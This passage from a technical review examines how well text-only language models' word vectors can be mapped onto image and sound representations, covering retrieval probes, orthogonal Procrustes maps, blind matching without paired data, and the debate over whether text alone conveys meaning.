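The unseen test leaves "cat" out of the training pairs, but not "white". The mapping can learn the direction of $W a_{\text{white}}$ from photographs of white dogs, plates and buses. It can then retrieve a white cat if BERT has merely copied some trace of the word "white" into the vector for "cat". The information about what white looks like would come from the training photographs. The same reasoning applies to the real mapping, although it is not linear. The detector makes it easier to learn what white looks like, because its training on attributes favoured image vectors that preserve colour.

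There is good evidence that BERT's vectors contain traces of neighbouring words. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) trained classifiers to predict a property of one word in a five-word sentence from the vector of another. In "The lawyer questioned the judge", for example, they used the vector for "questioned" to predict whether the lawyer was singular or plural. They chose the sentences so that static vectors of the other words gave no clue. BERT's vectors for all the words in the sentence strongly encoded the subject's number and whether it was a living thing. The subject's gender was harder to predict, and accuracy from the other words was about 75%. They did not test adjectives, but a trace of "white" in the vector for "cat" would be the same kind of effect.

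The adjective result therefore shows that BERT, unlike a static vector, can bind a description to the right noun at least sometimes. It is not evidence of visual knowledge. A test for that would also have to hold out the adjective, for example by training the mapping on captions that mention other colours but never white. If "white cat" still retrieved white cats, BERT must have learned from text how "white" relates to the other colours.

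### A second probe with fewer synonyms

Jiao and colleagues criticised the random split of 1,600 categories because it contains many synonyms. Their own probe, also from 2021, used MS-COCO's 80 official object categories and 413 more specific names for them. It mapped image vectors from DETR, another object detector, to words using a small network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

The 2021 study trained the mapping on 51,637 photographs with a single object each, then tested it on photographs with two to four objects by matching each object to its word in the caption. With two objects, chance is 50%. BERT vectors scored 98.7%, GloVe vectors 99.7% and random vectors 99.4%, so high accuracy on seen categories was not evidence of what the language models encode. Rescaling each vector to a standard mean and spread before the comparison was essential, as BERT scored only 52.3% without it.

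Jiao and colleagues then left eight kinds of object, including buses, pizzas and zebras, out of the training data. The table shows how often, in percent, the mapping gave these unseen objects the right word.

| Objects in the photograph | Random vectors | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 57.4 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 51.4 | 48.1 |

Both kinds of learned vector do much better than random ones. Since the eight objects have no close synonyms in the training data, this is better evidence of transfer than the random split. Random vectors score below chance because the mapping is biased towards words from its training data, a bias that also harmed the early image-labelling systems. BERT's lead over GloVe is small and disappears with four objects. DETR had also learned to detect all 80 categories, so this probe has the same problem with labels.

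In their most useful test, knowing an object's category didn't help, because for each of the 80 categories the gallery held 100 image regions that all showed that kind of object. BERT found the exact match 4.85% of the time (chance is 1%) and had it in the top five 17.5% of the time (chance is 5%). A static vector can do no better than chance here. This confirms that BERT's vectors distinguish scenes within a category, as the estimate from Ilharco and colleagues' figures suggested, although this test used seen categories.

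Most of the retrieved pictures also showed the other object named in the caption. When a caption mentioned a carrot, for example, the top results for its other object tended to include carrots. DETR computes each object's vector with information from the whole photograph, so the match could depend on the carrot in both the caption and the photograph rather than on the other object's appearance.

### Models trained with images

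Ilharco and colleagues also tested four models trained on text and images together. They gave these models only the captions, so any benefit had to come from the earlier training. The results are percentages for unseen categories.

| Model | MS-COCO captions in its training | CR@1 | IR@1 | IR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | No | 88.1 ± 2.4 | 12.0 ± 1.0 | 36.0 ± 0.9 |
| VL-BERT base | No | 88.7 ± 1.4 | 12.5 ± 1.0 | 37.6 ± 1.1 |
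| VL-BERT large | No | 88.7 ± 2.3 | 12.6 ± 1.1 | 37.5 ± 2.4 |
| LXMERT | Yes | 90.3 ± 1.2 | 13.7 ± 1.0 | 39.2 ± 2.5 |
| ViLBERT-MT | Yes | 90.8 ± 1.9 | 15.4 ± 1.2 | 42.4 ± 2.7 |

The study concludes that models trained with images slightly outperform BERT, but the advantage may come from training on MS-COCO in particular. The two versions of VL-BERT, which had trained on other captions, lead by 0.5 and 0.6 points in IR@1, within the variation between splits. Only the two models that had trained on MS-COCO lead by more.

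ViLBERT-MT's training was especially similar to this test. Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, started from BERT's weights and trained the model on 12 datasets. One of its tasks was to find the photograph that matches an MS-COCO caption. Its image vectors came from the same type of detector as the probe's, trained on the same photographs to predict objects and attributes. Lu and colleagues removed their own test photographs from the training data, but Ilharco and colleagues used a different test set, so ViLBERT-MT had probably trained on many of its photographs and captions. The model's 3.4-point lead could come from learning how things look or from familiarity with these captions, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

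### People, and the size of the gallery

To compare results with human performance, Ilharco and colleagues drew 100 test items at random from unseen categories. Seventeen people read captions with one object marked and picked the closest match from the 100 image patches. Together they made more than 1,000 choices.

| | IR@1 |
|---|---|
| Chance | 1% |
| BERT base | 43% |
| ViLBERT-MT | 53% |
| People | 76% |

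People missed about a quarter of the matches, presumably because several patches can fit the same caption, so 100% is not a realistic target. BERT scored 33 points lower than people. That gap reflects more than what BERT fails to encode, because the participants read the whole caption and looked at the actual patches, while the probe used only the vector of one noun, a small mapping and the detector's summary of each patch. With only 100 queries, BERT's 43% also has a standard error of about 5 points.

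BERT performs similarly here and in the main test, but it scores 43% here and 12% there because the galleries differ in size. Suppose that the correct image ranks $r$th among 1,000, and that a smaller gallery contains this image and 99 of the other 999, chosen at random. The correct image will rank first in the smaller gallery if none of the $r-1$ better-scoring images is chosen, which has a probability of about $0.9^{\,r-1}$. This probability is 0.66 for an image ranked fifth and 0.39 for one ranked tenth.

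In the full gallery, BERT ranked the correct image first for 12.0% of queries and second to fifth for another 24.0%. All of the first group would stay first in the smaller gallery, as would at least 66% of the second on average. That gives at least

$$12.0 + 0.66 \times 24.0 \approx 28\%,$$

before counting any of the 64% of queries whose correct image ranked lower. A rise to 43% is therefore possible with no change in the representation or the mapping.

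Identifying the right category also raises the score more when the gallery is small. In the full test, each query has about 60 competing images of the same kind on average, compared with about 6 in the test with people. If the 100 items covered 30 categories, a mapping that always found the right category but picked at random within it would score 30% on average.

Dividing each score by chance does not make the two comparable either. BERT's 12% on the larger gallery is 120 times chance, while its 43% on the smaller one is 43 times chance.

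## Linear maps and larger language models, 2022 to 2026

The text-only models in the 2021 study all had fewer than a billion parameters, but researchers soon applied simpler mappings to much larger models. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected vision models to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They kept the models frozen and trained a single matrix on captioned photographs. The matrix turned an image's vectors into vectors that GPT-J received in place of words, and GPT-J then wrote a caption.

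The results depended on how much the vision model had learned from language. For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the caption named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with a network trained on category labels, 13% with BEIT, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and 0.4% with an untrained network. When the caption named the wrong animal, that animal was about as close to the right one with BEIT as with CLIP.

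Captions are less direct evidence than retrieval scores, because the language model can fill in likely details. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-J may add a sandcastle to the caption for a beach only because the two often occur together in text. The language model may also do part of the conversion itself. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a similar matrix between CLIP and a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The mapped image vectors matched the features that Gemma uses for text only from around layer 18 of 26. A retrieval probe avoids both problems by comparing mapped vectors directly with word vectors.

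### Averaged images and averaged words

Li and colleagues ran such a probe on fourteen language models from the BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Their fourteen vision models came from three families: ResNet, trained to label photographs; SegFormer, trained to label photographs and then to divide scenes into labelled regions; and MAE, trained without labels to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures.

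The concepts came from ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of photographs. Li and colleagues kept categories that had more than 100 pictures and names that occur at least five times in Wikipedia. They excluded the 1,000 ImageNet categories that the vision models had been trained on, which avoids the main fault of the 2021 probe. Each concept had one image vector, averaged over its pictures, and each of its names had one word vector, averaged over Wikipedia sentences. The probe tests only categories, because averaging removes the differences between individual examples, such as two cats.

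Each of five random splits used 70% of the categories for training and 30% for testing. The gallery's 79,059 entries were 13,460 concept names and 65,599 other English words.

### The orthogonal map

Let the columns of $A$ be the image vectors of the training concepts and the columns of $B$ the matching word vectors. Li and colleagues chose the orthogonal matrix that brings the first set closest to the second:

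$$\Omega = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|RA - B\|_F .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so

$$\|RA - B\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(RAB^\top),$$

and only the last term depends on $R$. Let $BA^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i \ge 0$. With $Z = U^\top R V$, the trace equals $\sum_i \sigma_i z_{ii}$. Since $Z$ is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix. The solution is therefore

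$$\Omega = UV^\top .$$

Both spaces must have the same number of dimensions. When one had more, Li and colleagues reduced it with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.

An ordinary matrix can stretch some directions and flatten others, so it can amplify a faint visual signal in one space until it dominates. An orthogonal matrix preserves every distance and angle. If the image vectors for lemons and limes have a cosine of 0.9 and the word vectors have a cosine of 0.5, no orthogonal matrix can map both image vectors exactly onto their word vectors. More generally, Gideoni and colleagues prove that an orthogonal matrix can map every concept exactly onto its counterpart only if the dot product of any two concepts is the same in both spaces. Successful retrieval with an orthogonal map is therefore evidence that the two models had similar geometry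 before the fit. This evidence has to come from held-out categories, because the map can still overfit its training pairs. In 2,048 dimensions it has about 2.1 million free parameters, half as many as an ordinary matrix.

### How often images found their words

The best pair of models was ResNet152 and OPT-30B. The table compares it with three baselines, in percent.

| Mapping | P@1 | P@100 |
|---|---|---|
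| Random ranking | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| Images to the length and frequency of words | 0.0032 | 0.61 |
| OPT-30B to a shuffled copy of itself | 0.0000 | 0.11 |
| ResNet152 to OPT-30B | About 5 | 64.1 |

A correct name was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates for almost two thirds of the held-out concepts, but the nearest candidate was correct for only about one in twenty. The share with a correct name among the nearest ten (P@10) is uncertain, because Li and colleagues put it at "up to one in five" in one passage and at about a third in another. They give exact P@10 scores only for a different test with 1,690 candidates.

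The shuffled baseline is not very informative, because its training pairs are random and no mapping could do better than chance on its held-out words. The same was true of the 2021 control on unseen categories. The length and frequency baseline is more useful, because it rules out the possibility that the mapping only matches common words to commonly photographed things. The study did not include static vectors such as GloVe, although averaging over sentences also gives one fixed vector per word.

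Within each family, larger language models scored higher, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Using larger vision models raised scores less. Li and colleagues also obtained scores well above chance with as few as 297 training pairs, in a test where chance was just under 2%, compared with 0.15% in the main test.

ResNet models scored highest, followed by SegFormer and then MAE. Li and colleagues suggest that training on labels gives image vectors a weak bias towards named categories, so they regard the MAE results as the best evidence that vision and language share structure. The captioning results from 2022 fit this explanation. Merullo and colleagues found that BEIT scored 18.9 on a standard measure of caption quality, while a version also trained on category labels scored 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9.

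*Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) provides more direct evidence. An image classifier has one weight vector for each category, which it compares with the vector of a new image. These weight vectors had a higher neighbour overlap with the category names than averages of up to 50 images did. However, the text vectors came from CLIP, which was itself trained on images.

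Differences in dimension may also have helped ResNet. Reducing OPT-30B's word vectors to match the dimensions of ResNet152 kept 84% of their variance, compared with 76% for the largest MAE model and 60% for the largest SegFormer. These differences cannot explain the whole ranking, because SegFormer scored higher than MAE even though less of the variance was kept.

Training the vision model with captions had a much larger effect. In the test with 1,690 candidates, which included verbs and adjectives, P@1 with OPT-30B was 4.8% for ResNet152 and 39.1% for a CLIP image model.

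In the same test, a mapping fitted only on nouns also worked to some extent for adjectives and verbs. With ResNet152, P@100 was 57.3% for adjectives and 61.2% for verbs, where chance was below 8%. The top-ranked answer was almost never right, with a P@1 of 0.6% for adjectives and zero for verbs.

### Spelling among the neighbours

Li and colleagues listed some of the OPT-30B words retrieved for images encoded by the largest MAE model. For pictures of a carabiner, a metal clip used by climbers, the first five were "clamp", "wrench", "screwdriver", "socket wrench" and "carabiner", all reasonable answers for a small metal object. For a student union, the nearest words included "community center", "school" and "youth hostel".

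The neighbours for a royal palm are stranger. The list begins with "palmyra", "palmyra palm", "palm", "palais", "palatines" and "royal palm", and continues with "palazzi", "palazzo" and "palisades". Further down are "paladins", "palmtop" and "palaeography". Royal palms often stand in front of grand buildings, which might explain "palazzo" but not "palaeography". Like "palm", the unexpected words all start with "pal". OPT-30B apparently gives similar vectors to some words with similar spelling, so an image that lands near "palm" also lands near them.

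Unrelated words like these take up places in the ranking and lower the score, but shared spelling can also raise it. ImageNet has many compound names, such as "coconut palm", "oil palm" and "royal palm". Li and colleagues used OPT's vector for the last token of each name, and all three names end in "palm". If coconut palms are in the training data, the mapping learns where names ending in "palm" lie. It can then find "royal palm" because the two trees look alike and their names share a word, even if OPT encodes nothing about what royal palms look like.

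The published averages roughly suggest that compound names may account for some of the success. Li and colleagues counted meanings using BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary that lacks many of the multi-word names. Only about 282 of some 2,163 test names were in it. With ResNet152 and OPT-30B, P@100 averages 39.7% for the names in BabelNet, and the scores for all names imply about 63% for the rest. This is not conclusive, because compound names also tend to be rare and to have only one meaning. A baseline built from spelling alone would help to separate these explanations, but the study has none.

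### Common words and words with several meanings

The table gives P@100 for ResNet152 and OPT-30B, in percent, for different groups of test concepts.

| Property | Group | P@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings | One | 57.2 |
| | Two or three | 39.6 |
| | Four or more | 25.4 |
| Frequency rank in Wikipedia | Top 10,000 | 24.7 |
| | 10,000 to 100,000 | 56.1 |
| | Beyond 100,000 | 64.0 |
| Variation among a concept's pictures | Low | 70.5 |
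| | Medium | 63.4 |
| | High | 58.4 |

Words with multiple meanings did worse because a word's average vector blends its senses, while the pictures show only one. Words whose vectors varied more between sentences also did worse, at 43.7% compared with 67.6% for those that varied least.

The effect of frequency is more surprising, since OPT-30B was trained on far more text about common things than about rare ones. Frequency may not be the cause, because common words usually have more meanings and rare names are more often compounds. Li and colleagues report each property separately, so these effects cannot be distinguished. The groups also differ greatly in size, with only about 97 test names in the top 10,000.

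Variation among pictures, which Li and colleagues call image dispersion, clearly lowered ResNet's scores. For the largest MAE model with OPT-30B, scores at low and high dispersion differed by only 2.4 points.

### The dispute over meaning

As part of their 2020 argument, Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on English text and also giving it a large collection of photographs, "without any connection between the text and the photos". Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They expect it to fail because nothing in its training connects words with what they refer to.

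Li and colleagues reply that this argument fails if one can align language and vision models with very few or no pairs. If the two models have similar geometry, a linear map is enough to connect "dog" with pictures of dogs. They conclude that their results strongly suggest the thought experiment is misleading.

That conclusion goes further than the results support. Li and colleagues fitted their map to pairs of images and words, which the thought experiment rules out. They accept that the case would be stronger without pairs. They tried three algorithms that align word vectors from two languages without a dictionary, and all three failed to align images with words. When started from a noisy version of the map learned from pairs, the algorithms could recover that map to some extent, so a good map exists even though they could not find it from scratch.

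The disagreement is partly about which claim the experiment tests. Retrieval on held-out categories supports the claim that text alone gives a language model some of the structure that a vision model learns from pictures, because a few hundred pairs can determine a rotation but do not contain the matches for thousands of other concepts. Bender and Koller's system would have to find the rotation itself and also answer questions about a particular photograph, such as how many dogs are jumping. Li and colleagues matched category averages with single words, so even a perfect score on their test would not show that a system could answer such questions.

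### Matching without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, looked for matches without any pairs. They started from the similarities within each space. Let $X_{ij}$ be the similarity between the average image vectors of categories $i$ and $j$, and let $Y$ hold the similarities between the word vectors, in unknown order. The method looks for the permutation $\pi$ that makes the two sets of similarities agree best:

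$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{i,j} \ell\left(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right),$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch, for example by the squared difference. It does not fit a map between the spaces.

Suppose there are three categories with these similarities.

| Categories | Images | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cat and airplane | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dog and airplane | 0.2 | 0.3 |

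If we count each pair of categories once, the correct matching has a total squared difference of 0.03. Swapping "cat" and "airplane" raises it to 0.51, so the method easily avoids that mistake. Swapping "cat" and "dog" raises it only to 0.05, and a small change in one similarity could make the swapped matching the better solution. Blind matching therefore tends to get broad distinctions right and to confuse similar categories.

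Schnaus and colleagues tested 32 vision models and 27 language models. Ten categories have 3.6 million possible matchings, few enough to check them all. Most models beat the chance level of 10%. DINOv2's highest accuracy was 80% on one collection of photographs and 100% on another with the same ten categories.

Finding the best matching is difficult, which may help explain why the algorithms Li and colleagues tried had failed. In one comparison on ten categories, two methods that can stop at a local optimum averaged 33.5% and 38.0%, while methods that found the best matching every time scored 100%.

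Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairs to choose the categories for their larger tests, selecting those whose similarities already agreed well between images and words. Matching arbitrary sets of categories was not reliable. Their algorithm could guarantee the best solution only up to about 40 categories, and its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of categories.

Most of the tests also relied on labels to group the images into categories before averaging. In one experiment, Schnaus and colleagues replaced the labels with automatic clustering, and the best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the images correctly. The researchers still supplied the ten correct category names, which Bender and Koller's system would not have.

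*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends blind matching to individual images and captions, aligning 21 combinations of vision and language models without paired data. On average, 15.4% of candidates ranked closer to the query than its true match, where chance is 50%. In a gallery of 1,000, about 154 wrong candidates would come before the right one, compared with fewer than one for CLIP. With ten categories, the alignment labeled 47.4% of images correctly.

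*From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) pools the vectors of many vision models, does the same for many language models, and connects the two pools with an orthogonal map. The algorithm alternates between estimating which images and texts belong together and fitting a Procrustes map to that estimate, using each map to improve the next estimate. Other researchers use a small number of known pairs, such as the 100 to 500 in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026).

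Méndez and colleagues also describe their method as needing no image-text pairs. They fit the mapping to a classifier's weight vectors and the names of its categories. But the classifier was trained on photographs that people had labelled, so its training did use pairs of images and words.

Text and images can therefore be matched to some degree without paired examples, which is evidence against the view that a language model learns nothing from text that could connect it with pictures. The connections are still too coarse for answering the kind of question Bender and Koller had in mind.

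### Do better language models match vision better?

Ruthardt and colleagues extended the comparison to newer language models. To test them on new categories, they trained a linear map from text vectors to DINOv2's image vectors with a contrastive loss. One of their four collections had 1,000 categories for training and 500 for testing, and another had 50 types of aircraft for training and 20 for testing. They described each category either by its name in phrases such as "a photo of a" or by a longer text. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

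| Text model | Category names | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 14.2 | 24.0 |
| ModernBERT | 28.9 | 24.8 |
| SentenceT5-XXL | 36.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.8 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42.8 | 44.5 |

An article about a bird can describe its plumage, so the score in the last column depends partly on information supplied during the test. The articles raised BERT-Large's score by 9.8 points and Gemma-2's by only 1.7. Ruthardt and colleagues suggest that large models have already learned such facts from their training text. But the articles lowered ModernBERT's score, so the way a model represents long texts also affects the result.

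GPT-type models did better than BERT-type ones. Gemma-2 outscored BERT-Large by 28.6 points, but when Ruthardt and colleagues compared models of both types with the same size and training data, the GPT-type models led by an average of 2.7 points. Most of the gap between Gemma-2 and BERT-Large must therefore have causes other than the difference in design, such as the amount of training text.

Accuracy also rose with a language model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.768 without the Phi-3 models, which did well on MMLU-Pro but poorly with images, and 0.523 with them. Ruthardt and colleagues think Phi-3's filtered and synthetic training text may contain less visual information. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so 0.523 is the safer estimate. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports a similar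 trend without a learned map, though not for mathematical reasoning.

Accuracy depended heavily on the direction of the mapping. A related system, with two-layer networks instead of a linear map, scored 52.8% on ImageNet when mapping text to images and 23.8% when mapping images to text. Ruthardt and colleagues attribute the gap to grammatical and other non-visual information in text vectors, which is hard to predict from an image. Hubness would also favour mapping the candidate labels into the image space, as Shigeto and colleagues had argued in 2015. Li and colleagues mapped images to text, so their scores may understate how much the image and text spaces share.

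Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024), in *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*, tested retrieval of whole captions and photographs. They trained a linear layer with a contrastive loss on 2.2 million captioned images, then measured recall at 10 on MS-COCO, averaged over caption-to-image and image-to-caption search. They first paired various vision models with one language model, then various language models with the vision model DINOv2.

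Most vision models scored between 50% and 75%, and MAE did clearly worse than the rest. A vision model's score correlated at 0.991 with its nearest-neighbour classification accuracy, but at only 0.847 with its linear classification accuracy, so grouping similar images together seems to matter more than separating categories with a plane. For language models, the score correlated at 0.994 with performance on 56 text tasks. The best language model, NV-Embed-2, scored 78.1%, close to the 80.1% of a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs.

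Zhang and colleagues did not hold out any categories, so these scores are weaker evidence of what a language model learned from text than Ruthardt and colleagues' scores. The 2.2 million captions used to train the linear layer probably covered almost every kind of object in MS-COCO. The high scores show that the two models' vectors contain enough information for a linear layer to connect them, but not how much of the connection existed before the layer was trained.

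The scores also depend on the mapping. With the same frozen models and training images, recall at 1 for finding photographs from captions was 11.1% with a linear layer and InfoNCE, 16.1% with a larger nonlinear layer, and 25.4% when the contrastive loss was changed as well.

A later test suggests that the scores are less useful for choosing among a wider range of vision models. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected 70 vision models to each of three language models and trained the combined systems to answer questions about images. Zhang and colleagues' linear probe predicted the systems' ranking with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67. A measure based on neighbour overlap, which needs no learned map, had correlations of 0.82 to 0.90.

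### How far the two spaces can agree

Gideoni and colleagues argue that larger models will not remove the remaining mismatch, because pictures and text contain different information. In one example from MS-COCO, the image vectors of two street scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their caption vectors had a similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs, each of a small bird on a branch, had nearly identical captions, with a similarity of 0.97, but their image vectors had a similarity of −0.06. Image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of the pairs of photographs they examined.

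In a comparison of the cosines of whole models, the typical difference between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models. This measure is hard to interpret because the same vision model differed even more from CLIP's image model, by 10.9 times the difference between two text models. Some models give high cosines to almost every pair of items, which affects the measure even if they rank similarities the same way as other models.

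Their analogy test does not have this problem. If "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", then the vector for king minus man plus woman should be close to queen. Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 such analogies. By chance, the correct concept would be among the ten nearest about 1.3% of the time. It was among them more than 75% of the time for every text model, including CLIP's, and less than 45% for every vision model. Many of the analogies concern countries and cities, which are hard to recognise from a few photographs.

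Differences like these rule out a linear map that carries every concept exactly onto its counterpart, by the theorem on linear relations. Gideoni and colleagues also found that, as a result, a system that joins a vision model to a language model can fail to recognise a concept that both models know if the concept is missing from the pairs used to connect them.

Retrieval needs much less than an exact map, because the correct word only has to be closer than most others.

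## Mapping language to sound, 2024

If text-only models encode structure in the world and not just something particular to pictures, a retrieval probe should also work with sounds. Ngo and Kim tested this in 2024. Researchers had begun mapping word vectors to other senses in 2015.

Kiela and Clark (2015), in *Multi- and Cross-Modal Semantics Beyond Vision*, represented each word's sound by up to 50 recordings that users of the website Freesound had tagged with it. They sorted short stretches of sound into 300 acoustic types and counted how often each type occurred. Then they left out one word at a time and fitted a linear regression on the rest. P@20 from words to sounds was 22.2%, compared with 4.0% by chance. Kiela, Bulat and Clark (2015), in *Grounding Semantics in Olfactory Perception*, did the same for 137 smell labels, such as "melon" and "licorice", using the chemical compounds that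 produce each smell. P@20 from words to compounds was 43.2%, compared with 13.5% by chance.

Xie and Virtanen (2019), in *Zero-Shot Audio Classification Based on Class Label Embeddings*, trained a matrix on 40 sound classes from four groups and tested it on the ten classes of a held-out fifth group, such as animals. Accuracy in choosing among only those ten names averaged 26%, compared with 10% by chance. It ranged from 17.0% for indoor sounds to 39.7% for natural ones. When they trained on one group instead of four, the average fell to about 17%.

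### The 2024 probe

Ngo and Kim used FSD50K, a collection of about 50,000 labelled recordings. They took the 100 most common sound classes and randomly split them into 70 for training and 30 for testing, repeating the split five times. They trained the two matrices, one for text and one for sound, with a contrastive loss on cosine similarities. The probe compares each recording from an unseen class with 144 class names, made up of the 100 classes and 44 others included only as distractors. The text vector for each class is the average of its name's token vectors when the name follows "the sound of".

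The table gives P@3, which Ngo and Kim call accuracy at 3, in percent. The columns are four audio models.

| Text vectors | PaSST | AudioMAE with labels | AudioMAE | PANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 25 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 24 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| T5 Large | 21 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| GloVe | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BERT Large | 20 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| word2vec | 17 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| BERT | 16 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
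| GPT-2 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL, permuted | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL, random weights | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With PaSST, every text model scored at least seven times chance, so the earlier findings are not limited to vision. Larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same family, but static vectors did nearly as well as the best models. GPT-2 XL beat GloVe by 5 points with PaSST, with standard errors of 3 points and 1 point, and by 2 or 3 points with the other three audio models. GPT-2 XL therefore probably has a small advantage, but one fixed vector per word is enough to achieve most of the score.

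As in the 2021 probe, the permuted control could hardly score above chance on unseen classes. The random-weight baseline could have been more informative by showing whether shared words in class names help retrieval. "Bass guitar" shares a word with "acoustic guitar" and "electric guitar", so even an untrained language model may give the three names similar vectors. However, Ngo and Kim describe the baseline as using "randomly initialized language/audio models". If both models were random, the audio vectors had also lost most of their structure, so the baseline's low scores don't rule out help from shared words.

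### Why the right name rarely comes first

P@1 was much lower than P@3. For GPT-2 XL with PaSST, P@1 was 4%, compared with 0.7% by chance. The next table shows the six unseen classes with the highest P@1 in one of the five splits, with scores in percent.

| Unseen class | P@1 | P@3 | Nearest training classes by text | Nearest training classes by sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female speech | 71 | 98 | Male speech, yell | Male speech, yell |
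| Dishes | 25 | 90 | Cutlery, keys jangling | Cutlery, keys jangling |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 9 | 64 | Subway, bus | Subway, gunshot |
| Scissors | 5 | 45 | Cutlery, keys jangling | Cutlery, keys jangling |
| Stream | 3 | 34 | Drip, splash | Splash, waves |
| Bass drum | 2 | 91 | Drum kit, snare drum | Drum kit, snare drum |

The name "bass drum" almost always ranked in the top three for bass drum recordings but almost never first. Training had placed the names "drum kit" and "snare drum" very close to their recordings, and accuracy on most training classes exceeded 97%. Bass drums sound similar to both, so their recordings are in the same area, slightly closer to the two trained names than to the untrained one.

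The early image-labelling systems had the same bias towards seen classes. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) measured it in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, using photographs of 40 seen and 10 unseen kinds of animal. One method labelled 70.1% of the unseen animals correctly when the gallery held only their ten names, but only 0.3% when it also held the 40 seen names. Chao and colleagues attribute the bias to training, which never uses unseen classes as counterexamples. Likewise, the sound probe's training included no bass drum recordings that could have lowered the mapping's score for "snare drum".

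Their correction, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \; \big( f_c(x) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[c \text{ is seen}] \big).$$

Suppose a bass drum recording has a similarity of 0.80 to "drum kit", 0.77 to "snare drum" and 0.74 to "bass drum", and only the first two are seen classes. Subtracting $\gamma = 0.1$ from the seen classes changes their scores to 0.70 and 0.67, so "bass drum" correctly ranks first. But a drum kit recording that scores 0.82 for "drum kit" and 0.75 for "bass drum" is now mislabelled, because its "drum kit" score falls to 0.72. Chao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy on seen and unseen classes over the whole range of $\gamma$.

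According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2024), all earlier work on recognising unseen classes from video with sound had used this correction. The bias also persists in other fields. *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (2026) reports a handwriting test in which accuracy was 93% for seen words and 77% for unseen ones.

Ngo and Kim did not correct for the bias, but P@3 avoids some of it by counting the right name as a hit even when two wrong names rank above it. The score therefore depends on how many similar classes the training data contains. A third kind of drum in the training set could have pushed "bass drum" down to fourth place, sharply lowering its P@3 without any change in what GPT-2 XL encodes. A single class can also account for much of P@1. If the 30 test classes count equally, female speech alone contributes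 71/30, or 2.4 points, of the P@1 in this split.

Ngo and Kim found that different text models tend to succeed on the same classes, especially speech and musical instruments. They suggest that text models may encode a common set of sounds well. Another explanation is that the training data contains classes similar to these, which would help every text model.

### How much the mapping matters

Ngo and Kim also tried a nonlinear mapping, which set negative coordinates to zero after each matrix, and an orthogonal Procrustes map fitted to the average sound vector of each class. With PaSST, mean P@3 over all the text models was 20% for the linear probe, 16% for the nonlinear mapping and 17% for Procrustes.

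The nonlinear probe's lower score suggests that extra flexibility did not help with only 70 training classes. Procrustes, which is limited to an orthogonal map, scored nearly as well as the linear probe with PaSST, so most of the linear probe's success there came from similarities between the two spaces that existed before training. With PANN, the linear probe scored 5% and Procrustes scored 2%, which is chance level.

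### What the audio model contributes

The choice of audio model affected the scores more than the choice of text model. The best audio model, PaSST, was trained on human labels at every stage. Its developers started with a network trained to label photographs, trained it to name sounds in AudioSet (about two million YouTube clips), and then trained it further on FSD50K. The probe also used FSD50K, so PaSST had already learned to name the "unseen" classes, probably from some of the same recordings. The object detector in the 2021 probe had a similar problem.

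Two versions of AudioMAE allow a cleaner comparison of training with and without labels. The first was trained without labels, by filling in hidden parts of spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency in a sound is over time. The second was trained further on AudioSet's labels. Averaged over the study's ten sets of text vectors, P@3 was 7.6% with the first version, 10.6% with the second, and 19.9% with PaSST.

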